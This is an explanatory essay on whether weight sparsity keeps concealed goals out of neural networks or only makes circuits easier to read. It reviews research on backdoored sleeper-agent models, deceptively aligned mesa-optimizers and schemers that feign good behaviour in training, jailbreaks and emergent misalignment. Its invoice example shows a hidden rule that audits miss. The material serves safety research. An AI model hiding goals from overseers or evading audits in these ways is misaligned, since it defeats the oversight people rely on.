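# Does sparsity keep concealed goals out of a neural network, or only make its circuits easier to read?

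## Weight sparsity, activation sparsity and the two claims made for them

A neural network is a function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable coefficients called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is the unit's activation, which other units receive as input. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Nobody specifies what an individual unit should do. Large language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), have billions of weights, and in most of these models nearly every weight is nonzero.

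A network can be sparse in two senses. Under weight sparsity, most of the weights are exactly zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Under activation sparsity, only a few units are active on any one input, however many weights the network has. Either property might seem relevant to the worry in AI safety that a model could have an aim its developers did not intend and tests of its behaviour do not reveal. One claim is that a network with few connections has no room for such an aim. Another is that anyone could find the aim by inspecting the network, which needs different evidence from the first claim.

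### Why dense networks are hard to read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, usually describe those computations as circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph, consisting of nodes, which are components or represented concepts, and the edges along which information flows between them. In a sparse network, a node can be a single unit and an edge a single nonzero weight. To find out what a node contributes, researchers ablate it, by setting it to zero or holding it at its average value, and measure how much worse the model performs. Pruning applies the same operation to many weights or units at once. Engineers prune models to shrink them, while interpretability researchers prune to isolate the circuit for one task,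 switching off everything the task doesn't need. This doesn't change the model under study.

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position and passes it from layer to layer. Each slot in the list is called a residual channel. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform information within a single position. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it.

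Circuits in a dense transformer are hard to read because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments on tiny networks that had five features to store and only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network gave each of the two most important ones its own direction and dropped the other three. Networks stored more than two features when each was rare, so that two seldom appeared together, but this caused some interference between them. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough dimensions to represent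 every feature separately.

Knowing the features would not be enough, because the same crowding affects the connections between them. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, discusses "interference weights", which arise because many features pass through the same narrow residual stream. Two features that never interact on real data can therefore still have a large effective weight between them, and someone who traces that weight will infer a function that does not exist.

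### Training a network with few nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tackle the problem during training instead of untangling a dense model afterwards. They take a transformer similar to GPT-2, typically with eight layers, and train it on Python code with a standard optimiser, AdamW. After every optimiser step they apply one extra operation to each weight matrix $W$:

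$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the optimiser's update, and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For example, if $k$ is 2 and a matrix has the entries 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, then 0.2 and 0.05 become zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. The nonzero budget, or $L_0$ norm, is the total number of weights that may differ from zero.

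The budget starts at the full size of the network and shrinks steadily over the first half of training (over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A weight that the operation sets to zero can become nonzero again at a later step, because the optimiser keeps computing updates for all the weights, including the zeros. The operation chooses which weights to keep by magnitude alone, so what a weight does affects the choice only to the extent that the loss has made useful weights large.

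Gao and colleagues limit the model's sparsity in two ways. They avoid cutting any neuron or attention channel below four nonzero values, because neurons with fewer tend to go dead. They also include a dense table of token pairs, which adjusts each prediction according to the most recent token. With their vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4 million entries. They see no loss of interpretability in leaving it dense because its role is simple.

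The researchers also impose a much milder activation sparsity. At each node location, the model keeps the largest quarter of its activations by magnitude and zeroes the rest. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse. Weight sparsity remains the main constraint. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers gives the reason for preferring it: if one treats the neurons and residual channels as the features, a network with few nonzero weights necessarily has few connections between features and no interference weights.

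Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable was still an unsolved problem when Barez and colleagues surveyed the field a year later. Anyone assessing a commercial system is therefore unlikely to be working with a weight-sparse model.

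### Mixture-of-experts models are not weight-sparse

They may well have a mixture-of-experts model, which people also call sparse. Such a model divides its MLP layers into many separate blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them to run on each token. Mistral, for example, lists 128 experts for its Mistral Small 4, of which 4 run on each token. The model has 119 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion of them, or 5%, for each token.

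The other 95% of the parameters still have to stay in memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes, and the router may use any of them for the next token. Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. This matters for hidden aims because routing limits only how much of the network acts on one input. A behaviour that needs to act only on rare inputs can easily stay within that limit, and an expert that the router seldom picks could contain a lot of circuitry that ordinary testing hardly exercises.

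Activation sparsity can also be less strict than it looks. Barez and colleagues describe softmax linear units, a 2022 activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that one strong response suppresses the others. More neurons came to represent single concepts, but the suppressed neurons still had many features compressed into them at low magnitudes, and a later normalisation step could scale those small values back up.

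### Dormant behaviour and goals at work in training

A concealed goal is an objective that guides a model's behaviour, differs from the intended one, and is not apparent in training or testing. Good test results are therefore weak evidence against it. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but verifying that it lacks one requires looking at the mechanism.

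Concealed behaviour can be dormant, meaning that its machinery has no effect on any training input and acts only under conditions that never occur in training. The best-known demonstration is the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises. They trained language models with backdoors, which are harmful behaviours set off by a specific trigger in the input. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and in some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. However, each backdoor had to be installed by training on it, so its machinery was active at that stage and dormant only during later training on inputs without the trigger.

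A goal can also affect a model's behavior throughout training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a "deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer", a trained model that searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the one its developers trained it for. It performs well in training because doing so serves its own objective, for instance by keeping it from being modified, and it is likely to stop performing well as soon as it no longer needs to. The goal in such a model helps produce the right answers, so ablating the machinery behind that goal would make the model worse at its training task.

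A procedure that removes weights with no use in training might therefore remove a dormant behaviour, but there is no obvious reason it would remove a goal that keeps the loss low. A model might also have both, pursuing its own objective on every training input while containing a mechanism for defecting that no training input triggers.

### Exclusion and readability

The exclusion claim is that a sparse network lacks the capacity for a concealed goal, or that sparse training removes it. The readability claim is that sparsity makes circuits easier to understand, whatever those circuits do.

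Gao and colleagues argue that sparsity makes circuits easier to read. Their main evidence is that circuits for simple coding tasks are roughly 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss. OpenAI's account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), also presents readability as the central hope, suggesting that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, may be simpler and easier to understand. Gao and colleagues come closest to claiming that sparsity keeps concealed goals out when they remark that the constraint discourages a model from using more neurons than it needs for a concept. That remark concerns how economically a model represents a concept and leaves open which concepts it represents. They also suggest training sparse counterparts of dense models on narrow sets of examples involving deception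 or goal-seeking, as a tool for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). There would be little point in doing so if sparse circuits could not contain deception or goal-seeking.

A toy network is enough to separate the two claims. Suppose a company trains a single unit to approve invoices. The unit has 1,000 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1 and records one fact about the invoice, and after sparse training three of its weights are nonzero:

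$$\text{score} = s - o + 2k$$

The input $s$ is 1 if a manager has signed the invoice, $o$ is 1 if the amount is over the limit, and $k$ is 1 if the payee is one particular account. The unit approves any invoice that scores above 0.5. For ordinary payees, it does what the company wanted. A signed invoice within the limit scores 1 and is approved, and every other combination scores 0 or less. An invoice from the special account scores at least 1 even if it is unsigned and over the limit, so the unit always approves it.

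In this network 99.7% of the weights are zero, and reading the three nonzero weights is enough to understand it completely. The claim that sparsity makes circuits easier to read therefore holds for this network, but the claim that it keeps out concealed goals fails, because the unintended rule uses only one weight and fits within the limit on nonzero weights.

The example also shows how an audit could miss the rule. If no invoice in the training data came from the special account, then $k$ was always 0 and the rule is dormant. An auditor who prunes the network to find the circuit for approving ordinary invoices will freeze $k$ at its average value, which is 0, and see no loss of performance. The pruned circuit, $s - o$, is small, clear and accurate for the task, but it leaves out the weight on $k$.

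A defender of exclusion can fairly object that a rule about one account is not a goal. To pursue an objective across varied situations, a model presumably needs to represent the objective and judge which actions further it. To keep the objective hidden, it may also need to work out when good behaviour serves that objective. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related point in a comment on the forum post announcing the research, leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). He presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels, and asked how the method would scale to larger circuits.

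The first question is therefore whether a concealed goal would need more nonzero weights than the network is allowed. If the goal could fit, the next question is whether sparse training would remove it, and the answer may differ between a dormant behaviour and an active goal. Showing that the goal cannot fit, or that training reliably removes it, would show that sparsity keeps the goal out, without anyone having to read a circuit.

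Failing that, the judge has to rely on inspection, which can go wrong in several ways. People may be unable to understand the circuits, or may misread them. A circuit that people read correctly may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the full model's computation. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes such cases from a replication of work by Gao and colleagues. The inspected circuits may also cover too little of the model for the absence of a goal in them to be strong evidence that the model has none. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, but not all, can be explained individually, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

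## Estimating how many parameters a concealed goal needs

Showing that a concealed goal could not fit within the nonzero budget would require a lower bound, which is an argument that any working version of the goal needs at least a certain number of weights. Most of the relevant estimates and experiments instead concern how few parameters are enough to redirect a model. These numbers are often tiny, but they aren't all counts of the same thing.

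### Bits, trained numbers and nonzero weights

The size of a goal can mean the number of bits needed to describe it. Picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, however complicated the item is. Size can also mean how many numbers training has to adjust to give a model the goal, or how many nonzero weights the finished network uses to implement it. Weight sparsity limits only the number of nonzero weights.

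These counts can differ enormously. If a developer multiplies a million weights by a single factor and trains only that factor, training adjusts one number but changes a million weights. In the invoice example, the rule favouring one account uses a single nonzero weight, but it takes about 10 bits just to specify which of the 1,000 inputs that weight applies to.

### Carlsmith's estimates

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether models might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He calls such models schemers. One argument for expecting them is that almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could settle on a very simple one, whereas a goal like following instructions honestly might be complicated. Carlsmith roughly estimated how many fewer parameters the simpler goal could need.

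He starts with the cost of representing a concept at all. A model like GPT-4 has on the order of a trillion parameters and seems to represent a great many human concepts. Suppose that at most 1% of its capacity goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Then each takes at most about

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6}$$

parameters. Strictly speaking this is an average, so a particular concept could cost more, but Carlsmith regards the estimate as conservative.

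A schemer would need the concept of honesty anyway, because it has to understand what its overseers want in order to appear to comply. The relevant number is therefore how many extra parameters a model needs to pursue a concept it already has. Carlsmith describes this using a "pointer", an idea he takes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The part of the model that holds its goal refers to the existing concept instead of storing a second copy. If the model had $2^{50}$ concepts (about a million billion), each could have its own 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a concept would take 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

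Carlsmith puts little weight on this picture. He doubts that anyone should rely on the idea of pointers, and he expects the details of the calculation to be tricky. One parameter per bit is also a convention, since nobody has measured how efficiently a network encodes its goals.

A concealed goal would take up a larger share of a weight-sparse model, but it could still fit. Gao and colleagues could keep circuits readable in networks of up to roughly 10 million nonzero weights. In a network of that size, a goal that needed fifty weights would use 1 in 200,000 of them, and one that needed a million would use a tenth.

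The estimate of a million doesn't carry over well, however, because Carlsmith derived it from the size of a much larger model. A network with 10 million nonzero weights can't store 10,000 concepts at a million weights each. If it also devoted 1% of its weights to 10,000 concepts, each would get 10 weights. So either each concept takes far fewer than a million weights in a network of this size, or the network has far fewer than 10,000 concepts. For example, a model trained only on Python code might have no concept of honesty or of being overseen, and a pointer takes few weights only if the network already has the concept it points to.

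Fifty bits might also need fewer than 50 weights. In a dense network every position holds a nonzero weight, so the positions carry no information. In a sparse network, a nonzero weight carries information through its location as well as its value. Choosing one place among 10 billion takes

$$\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33 \text{ bits},$$

and choosing two takes about 65, which is more than enough to label $2^{50}$ concepts. The average is lower across a full budget, because swapping two positions in the list of occupied places doesn't produce a new pattern. The number of ways to place 10 million weights among 10 billion positions corresponds to about 114 million bits, or 11 bits per weight.

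This is a limit on how much information the positions could hold, and it doesn't show that two weights can hold a goal. Each weight connects two particular units, so it can't serve as an arbitrary code. Two weights could redirect a model only if the units they connect already represent the right things and affect the right decisions.

### Training 13 numbers

Fine-tuning experiments, which train an existing model further, give some idea of how few trained parameters are needed to change a capable model. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, so that $W' = W + AB$. At rank one, $A$ is a single column and $B$ a single row, but their product has an entry for every weight in $W$. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 10,240 trained numbers and can change all 26 million weights.

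Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves each matrix frozen and adds the update

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}.$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the weight matrix and capture its strongest directions (the top two, in the main experiments). Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices share.

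The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. The model attempted each problem four times per pass through the data and was rewarded when its final answer was exactly right. Before training, it solved 76% of the test problems. With 13 trained parameters it solved 91%, and with 120 it solved 95%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

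The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters than training on written solutions because its signal is cleaner. A reward indicates only whether an answer was right, whereas a model trained on a written solution has to learn all its details, including many that have nothing to do with solving the problem.

The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes (208 bits), which was enough to specify a large improvement, given the model and the fixed matrices. But the update altered weights throughout the network, so the experiment provides no evidence that 13 nonzero weights would be enough. Applying such an update to a weight-sparse model would generally make many of its zero weights nonzero, exceeding the number allowed.

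How much the model learned is also unclear. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may already have had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The untrained model's score gives this some support, because it depends on the set-up. In a separate set of runs, which trained on harder problems, the same untrained model is listed as scoring 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Some of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore come from presenting answers in a more suitable form. The effect is clearer on the average of six mathematics benchmarks, where training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

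The results cover only mathematics, and they vary between models. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before.

### Misalignment from small adapters

Research on emergent misalignment is closer to the question than improvement in mathematics, which is not a goal. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, have the same effect. The resulting models aren't known to pursue any objective, and their behaviour is easy to notice in testing, but the experiments do show how much training it takes to change a model's behaviour across many subjects.

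Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter could be enough to make a model give misaligned answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *An Emergent Mirage*. They froze the model's own weights, trained one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice, and collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless open-ended questions. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training on the risky advice began.

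Other results from Rao and colleagues are a reason for caution. Training on good financial advice at first seemed to realign the model within about 40 examples and protect it against being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the effect is real but very sensitive to superficial features of the data.

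Changing a model's behavior doesn't always require an adapter. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained a single steering vector to make a 14-billion-parameter coding model produce one piece of malicious code. A steering vector is a list of numbers, in this case 5,120, that is added to a model's internal activations. The steered model often refused to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppresses refusals.

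Together they affected unrelated answers. When the model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, 27 of 100 answers contained the string "surveil" with one of the malicious-code vectors. None did without steering or with only the anti-refusal vector. Most of the answers were still not misaligned. Vectors trained on different pieces of code pointed in fairly different directions, so no single direction accounted for misalignment.

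The forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* (2025) reports a similar result for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Adapters in a single layer were enough to misalign it, but steering vectors extracted from those adapters reproduced only part of the effect.

One reason so few parameters are needed may be that the training points the model towards a concept it already has. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases in which fine-tuned models generalise surprisingly far from their training data. In many of them, the LoRA update had essentially added one constant vector that steered the model towards a general concept. This was true even for a backdoor task, where adding the vector on every input was enough, although one would expect the model to need a separate mechanism for detecting the trigger.

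This is fairly close to Carlsmith's pointer, and it suggests that limiting what training can change might not help. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of answers to unrelated questions that were both coherent and misaligned fell as the adapters' capacity increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead, it was 0.3%.

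Their explanation is that a small adapter can't build a dedicated circuit for writing insecure code, so it relies on a general "misaligned persona" that the model already represents and that makes insecure code somewhat more likely. A larger adapter has room for that circuit, so it doesn't need the persona.

If a tight weight budget had the same effect, sparsity could lead a model to reuse a broad, harmful disposition where a dense model would learn something narrow. This is speculative, because Drake and Eberstadt limited the rank of an update to a dense model, which is very different from limiting the number of nonzero weights from the start. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- or 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, even though it had the most capacity.

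*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares existing and new behaviours more directly. Google's Gemma 3 27B is known to express emotional distress in some circumstances, and training 5% of its parameters brought out this behaviour about as strongly as training all of them. Teaching it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, required training at least 25%. Five per cent of 27 billion is still more than a billion parameters, so the absolute number doesn't indicate how large a goal is. The difference between the behaviours is more informative, because it suggests that the number of parameters needed depends on how much of the behaviour the model already has.

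### Removing harmful compliance

Pruning experiments count individual weights, so they are more relevant to sparsity than adapter experiments are. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that let a model comply with harmful requests. They studied three alignment-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B.

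The researchers first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. They then scored each weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the harmful answers. The score estimates what would happen if the weight were zero. A strongly negative score means that removing the weight would make the harmful answers less likely. The team took the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

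This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The researchers then tried to get harmful answers from the pruned models using jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's refusals. In one of the hardest tests, they disabled refusals and also wrote the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Under this attack, pruning cut the Llama model's harmfulness score by 82% with a loss of no more than 5 percentage points on a test of factual knowledge. When a loss of up to 10 points was allowed, the score fell by 97%.

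Several controls suggest that the specific weights mattered. Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size and location in the network, had almost no effect. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers, but by less. When the researchers used the same method to target factual recall, factual accuracy and harmful output fell together, so they couldn't separate factual recall from the model's other abilities. The method therefore doesn't find a small, removable set of weights for every capability.

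Pruning also raised the share of harmless requests for financial advice that the Llama model refused from 2% to 70%. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on harmful advice, used its answers to identify important weights, and removed those weights from the original model. When they fine-tuned the pruned model on the same advice, it learned to give bad advice equally well but was less likely to misbehave on other subjects. Removing weights identified with one kind of advice usually also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Removing random weights did not reduce misalignment.

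If 40,000 to 80,000 weights were enough to produce harmful answers, they would take up less than 1% of a 10-million-weight budget. But the researchers say explicitly that they have shown only that these weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient. When they kept only the identified weights and set everything else to zero, the model stopped working. The mechanism also includes general language abilities that many other tasks need.

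Other results suggest that the mechanism is larger than the set of weights removed. In the Llama model, pruning had to cover half of the layers to match the effect of pruning all of them, and in the two Qwen models, pruning even the best half had a smaller effect. The number of critical weights also depends on the model's training. In checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, pruning that caused the same loss of factual knowledge reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after a later stage that trained the model to prefer some answers over others. The researchers think alignment training concentrates harmful behaviour in fewer weights. If so, the number of critical weights reflects a model's training history as well as the complexity of the behaviour.

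### What the small numbers depend on

All of these interventions acted on large, dense models that already had most of the abilities needed. The 13 trained numbers adjusted a model with billions of parameters, and Morris and colleagues found that very small updates helped only larger models. In the experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, low-rank training on insecure code caused widespread misalignment only in the largest model. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful behaviour from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, though they could in larger ones. In a sparse network, the parameter budget must also cover the existing circuits that a small change relies on.

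Concealing a goal may require more machinery still. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to do reasoning that an honest model doesn't. It has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to act against its overseers. If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. In his example, a model performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input and uses ten of them to decide to play along. Those ten steps are 0.1% of its computation, whereas the million parameters for a concept like honesty are only 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. His best guess is that the extra reasoning outweighs what a simple goal saves, although he thinks both effects could be too small to matter.

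A limit on nonzero weights doesn't directly restrict how many steps of computation a network can perform, but Carlsmith notes that the extra reasoning may need parameters of its own. How many depends on what else the model does. A model that already plans ahead and predicts how people will react could use the same circuits to work out that it should hide its goal, while one without those abilities would have to develop them.

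Sparsity could also increase the number of parameters a goal needs. In a dense model, adding one vector to the residual stream can influence thousands of units at once. In a weight-sparse model, each unit has only a few connections, so a goal that affects many kinds of decision may need separate connections to each of them. It would need fewer if those decisions already passed through a few shared units, as they might in a model with a general-purpose planner.

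Daniel Kokotajlo therefore has good reason to expect that circuits for high-level goals would be far larger than those in the work by Gao and colleagues. That expectation is a good reason to doubt that the circuits found so far are representative of a goal's circuit, but a much weaker argument that a goal wouldn't fit. One of the smallest circuits in that work, which closes a quoted string, has nine edges. A circuit a thousand times larger would have 9,000, or less than 0.1% of a budget of 10 million. A circuit would have to be more than a million times larger than the nine-edge one to exceed that budget.

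The ability to understand and deceive an overseer is probably a tighter constraint than the goal itself. A small model that knows only Python may well lack that ability, but a dense model with the same limitations would be just as safe in this respect, so the safety would come from limited ability rather than sparsity. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. A more capable model would already have more of the necessary concepts and planning because ordinary tasks require them, so a concealed goal would need fewer additional weights. Even if those weights would fit, sparse training might not leave them in place.

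## Asking whether the smallest circuit for a task could deceive

The strongest theoretical argument that pressure towards small size would remove a concealed goal predates weight-sparse transformers. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, in which signals run from inputs to outputs without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Unlike the circuits that interpretability researchers isolate within a larger network, it is a complete program. A daemon, much like a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer, predicts well only as long as doing so serves its own aims.

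Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon. For example, a circuit of 10,000 gates might predict somebody's behaviour and use 1,000 of those gates to reason about whether it should predict well. In training, it always concludes that it should. Replacing those 1,000 gates with a fixed "yes" gives a circuit of 9,000 gates that predicts equally well and can never decide to stop, so the original was not the smallest. Christiano's intuition was that a daemon must do the prediction somewhere, so a smaller circuit that does only the prediction ought to exist.

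The forum post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* conjectures that if a set of tasks can be solved without deception, then any program that is minimal among those reaching a required level of performance is not deceptive. "Minimal" can mean having the fewest steps to run, the fewest gates, or the smallest circuit depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The number of gates is the closest of these to a count of nonzero weights.

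The restriction on tasks matters because a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a game may have to contain a model of the opponent, including its plans. One commenter on Christiano's question imagined an opponent that changes its behaviour after the training games end, so a circuit that reproduces its behaviour will change too. Another pointed out that the smallest circuit for simulating arbitrary computer programs will simulate a scheming program if someone supplies one. Christiano wanted to exclude such cases by considering only "generic" problems, but he didn't expect to have a clear definition of "generic" or of "daemon" before finding a proof. It isn't obvious that language modelling would count as generic, since much of the text a model learns to predict comes from people with plans, some of whom are lying.

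### Obfuscated goals

The natural way to prove the conjecture would be to give a procedure that finds any daemon's reasoning about whether to cooperate and removes it. Christiano saw a serious obstacle in that the parts of a computation can be tangled together. In the extreme case, the daemon might be cryptographically obfuscated, so that nobody could feasibly work out what its parts do, even with the whole circuit in front of them. No efficient procedure could turn such a circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem.

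A commenter replied that the recipe needn't be efficient, because the conjecture is only that a smaller circuit exists. The commenter is right, and obfuscation doesn't disprove the conjecture. Obfuscating a circuit makes it bigger, so the original is already a smaller circuit. But a proof can't leave out obfuscated circuits, because they are an extreme case of tangled computation, with no clear boundary between them and plain circuits.

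The obstacle is also practical, because a smaller circuit without the daemon helps only if training can find it in a reasonable amount of time.

### Hubinger's reduction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive if two assumptions hold. He first compares favouring short programs with favouring fast ones. Given plenty of computation, a short program can be a powerful optimiser with a simple goal, and most simple goals are not the intended one. Favouring fast programs might help, because a program that behaves well only during training has to keep checking whether training is over, and penalising computation might favour a program without that check. But Hubinger worries that the smallest circuit might do machine learning of its own, and that what it learned need not be small or safe.

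He treats a task as an environment with states, available actions, rules for what each action leads to, and rewards. A policy chooses an action in each state, and $V_T(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on task $T$. He then assumes a set of tasks $T_1, \dots, T_n$ with two properties:

- The smallest circuit that reaches some average performance $R$ across the set works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it.
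- On at least one of the tasks, $T_{\text{bad}}$, the policy it finds is deceptive.

The remaining step is to build a single task, $M$, out of the whole set. Its states are the states of all the original tasks, kept separate. Each state keeps its own actions and rewards, and no action leads from one original task to another. $M$ starts by drawing one of the tasks at random. If every task is equally likely, then

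$$V_M(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{T_i}(\pi).$$

A circuit therefore reaches $R$ on $M$ exactly when it averages $R$ on the original set, so the smallest circuit that does this is the same in both cases. Whenever $M$ starts in $T_{\text{bad}}$, that circuit finds a deceptive policy and runs it, so $M$ is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

An extension of the invoice example shows how a very small circuit could produce something unwanted. Suppose each task is to approve invoices for a different company. The circuit gets a sample of the company's past invoices with the correct decisions, then has to decide on new ones. It could store a rule for every company, at 50 gates each, or use a single learning procedure of 20,000 gates that works out the rule from the sample. Storing the rules takes fewer gates than the learning procedure for 100 companies (5,000), but more for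 1,000 companies (50,000).

Suppose the procedure starts with a standard set of weights and changes a weight only when it causes a mistake on the sample. The starting weight on $k$, which marks invoices from one account, is 2, because most of the companies approve everything from that account. One company doesn't, but the account never appears in its sample or in the invoices used for scoring. For that company, the procedure produces the same rule as before, $s - o + 2k$, with its unwanted exception. The rule $s - o$ would be smaller and would score just as well. But a step that deleted untested weights would add gates to the procedure, so the smallest circuit for all the companies doesn't produce the smallest rule for this one.

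Hubinger calls the general difficulty "forwarding the guarantee". Selecting for a small circuit gives that circuit no incentive to look for small circuits itself.

The rule in the example isn't deceptive, because nothing in it plans or has a goal. For the reduction to produce deception, one of the tasks has to be complex enough that the learned policy is a planner that performs well so that the search will select it. Hubinger thinks this is plausible because a fast search would probably favour simple policies, and he expects the simplest policy for a sufficiently complex task to be an optimiser with the wrong goal. This argument supports the second assumption but doesn't prove it.

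The circuit also doesn't have to store the deceptive policy, because its gates carry out the search and the policy appears only when the circuit runs on the relevant task. If a weight-sparse model worked like this, someone could read every nonzero weight and find a learning procedure but not the goal. They would still have to work out what the procedure learns from each kind of input.

### Why not store the answers?

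Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument for cutting out deception should also apply to search. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly. If they could, that program would be faster than one that first has to learn how. By the same reasoning, an optimal program would contain the results of a search but not the search itself. At the extreme, it could be a giant lookup table of the right output for every input.

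Hubinger had partly anticipated this. He expected a lookup table to be smaller than a learning procedure when there are few tasks, but the table grows with every task added, while the procedure can stay the same size. In reply to Shah, he added that a minimal circuit differs from a fastest program because a program can look up one entry in a huge table and ignore the rest, while a circuit contains every entry whatever the input. A table covering all 30-bit inputs needs about a billion entries. Hubinger's own example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He thought that, for a large enough set of such functions, it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent, which moves downhill step by step.

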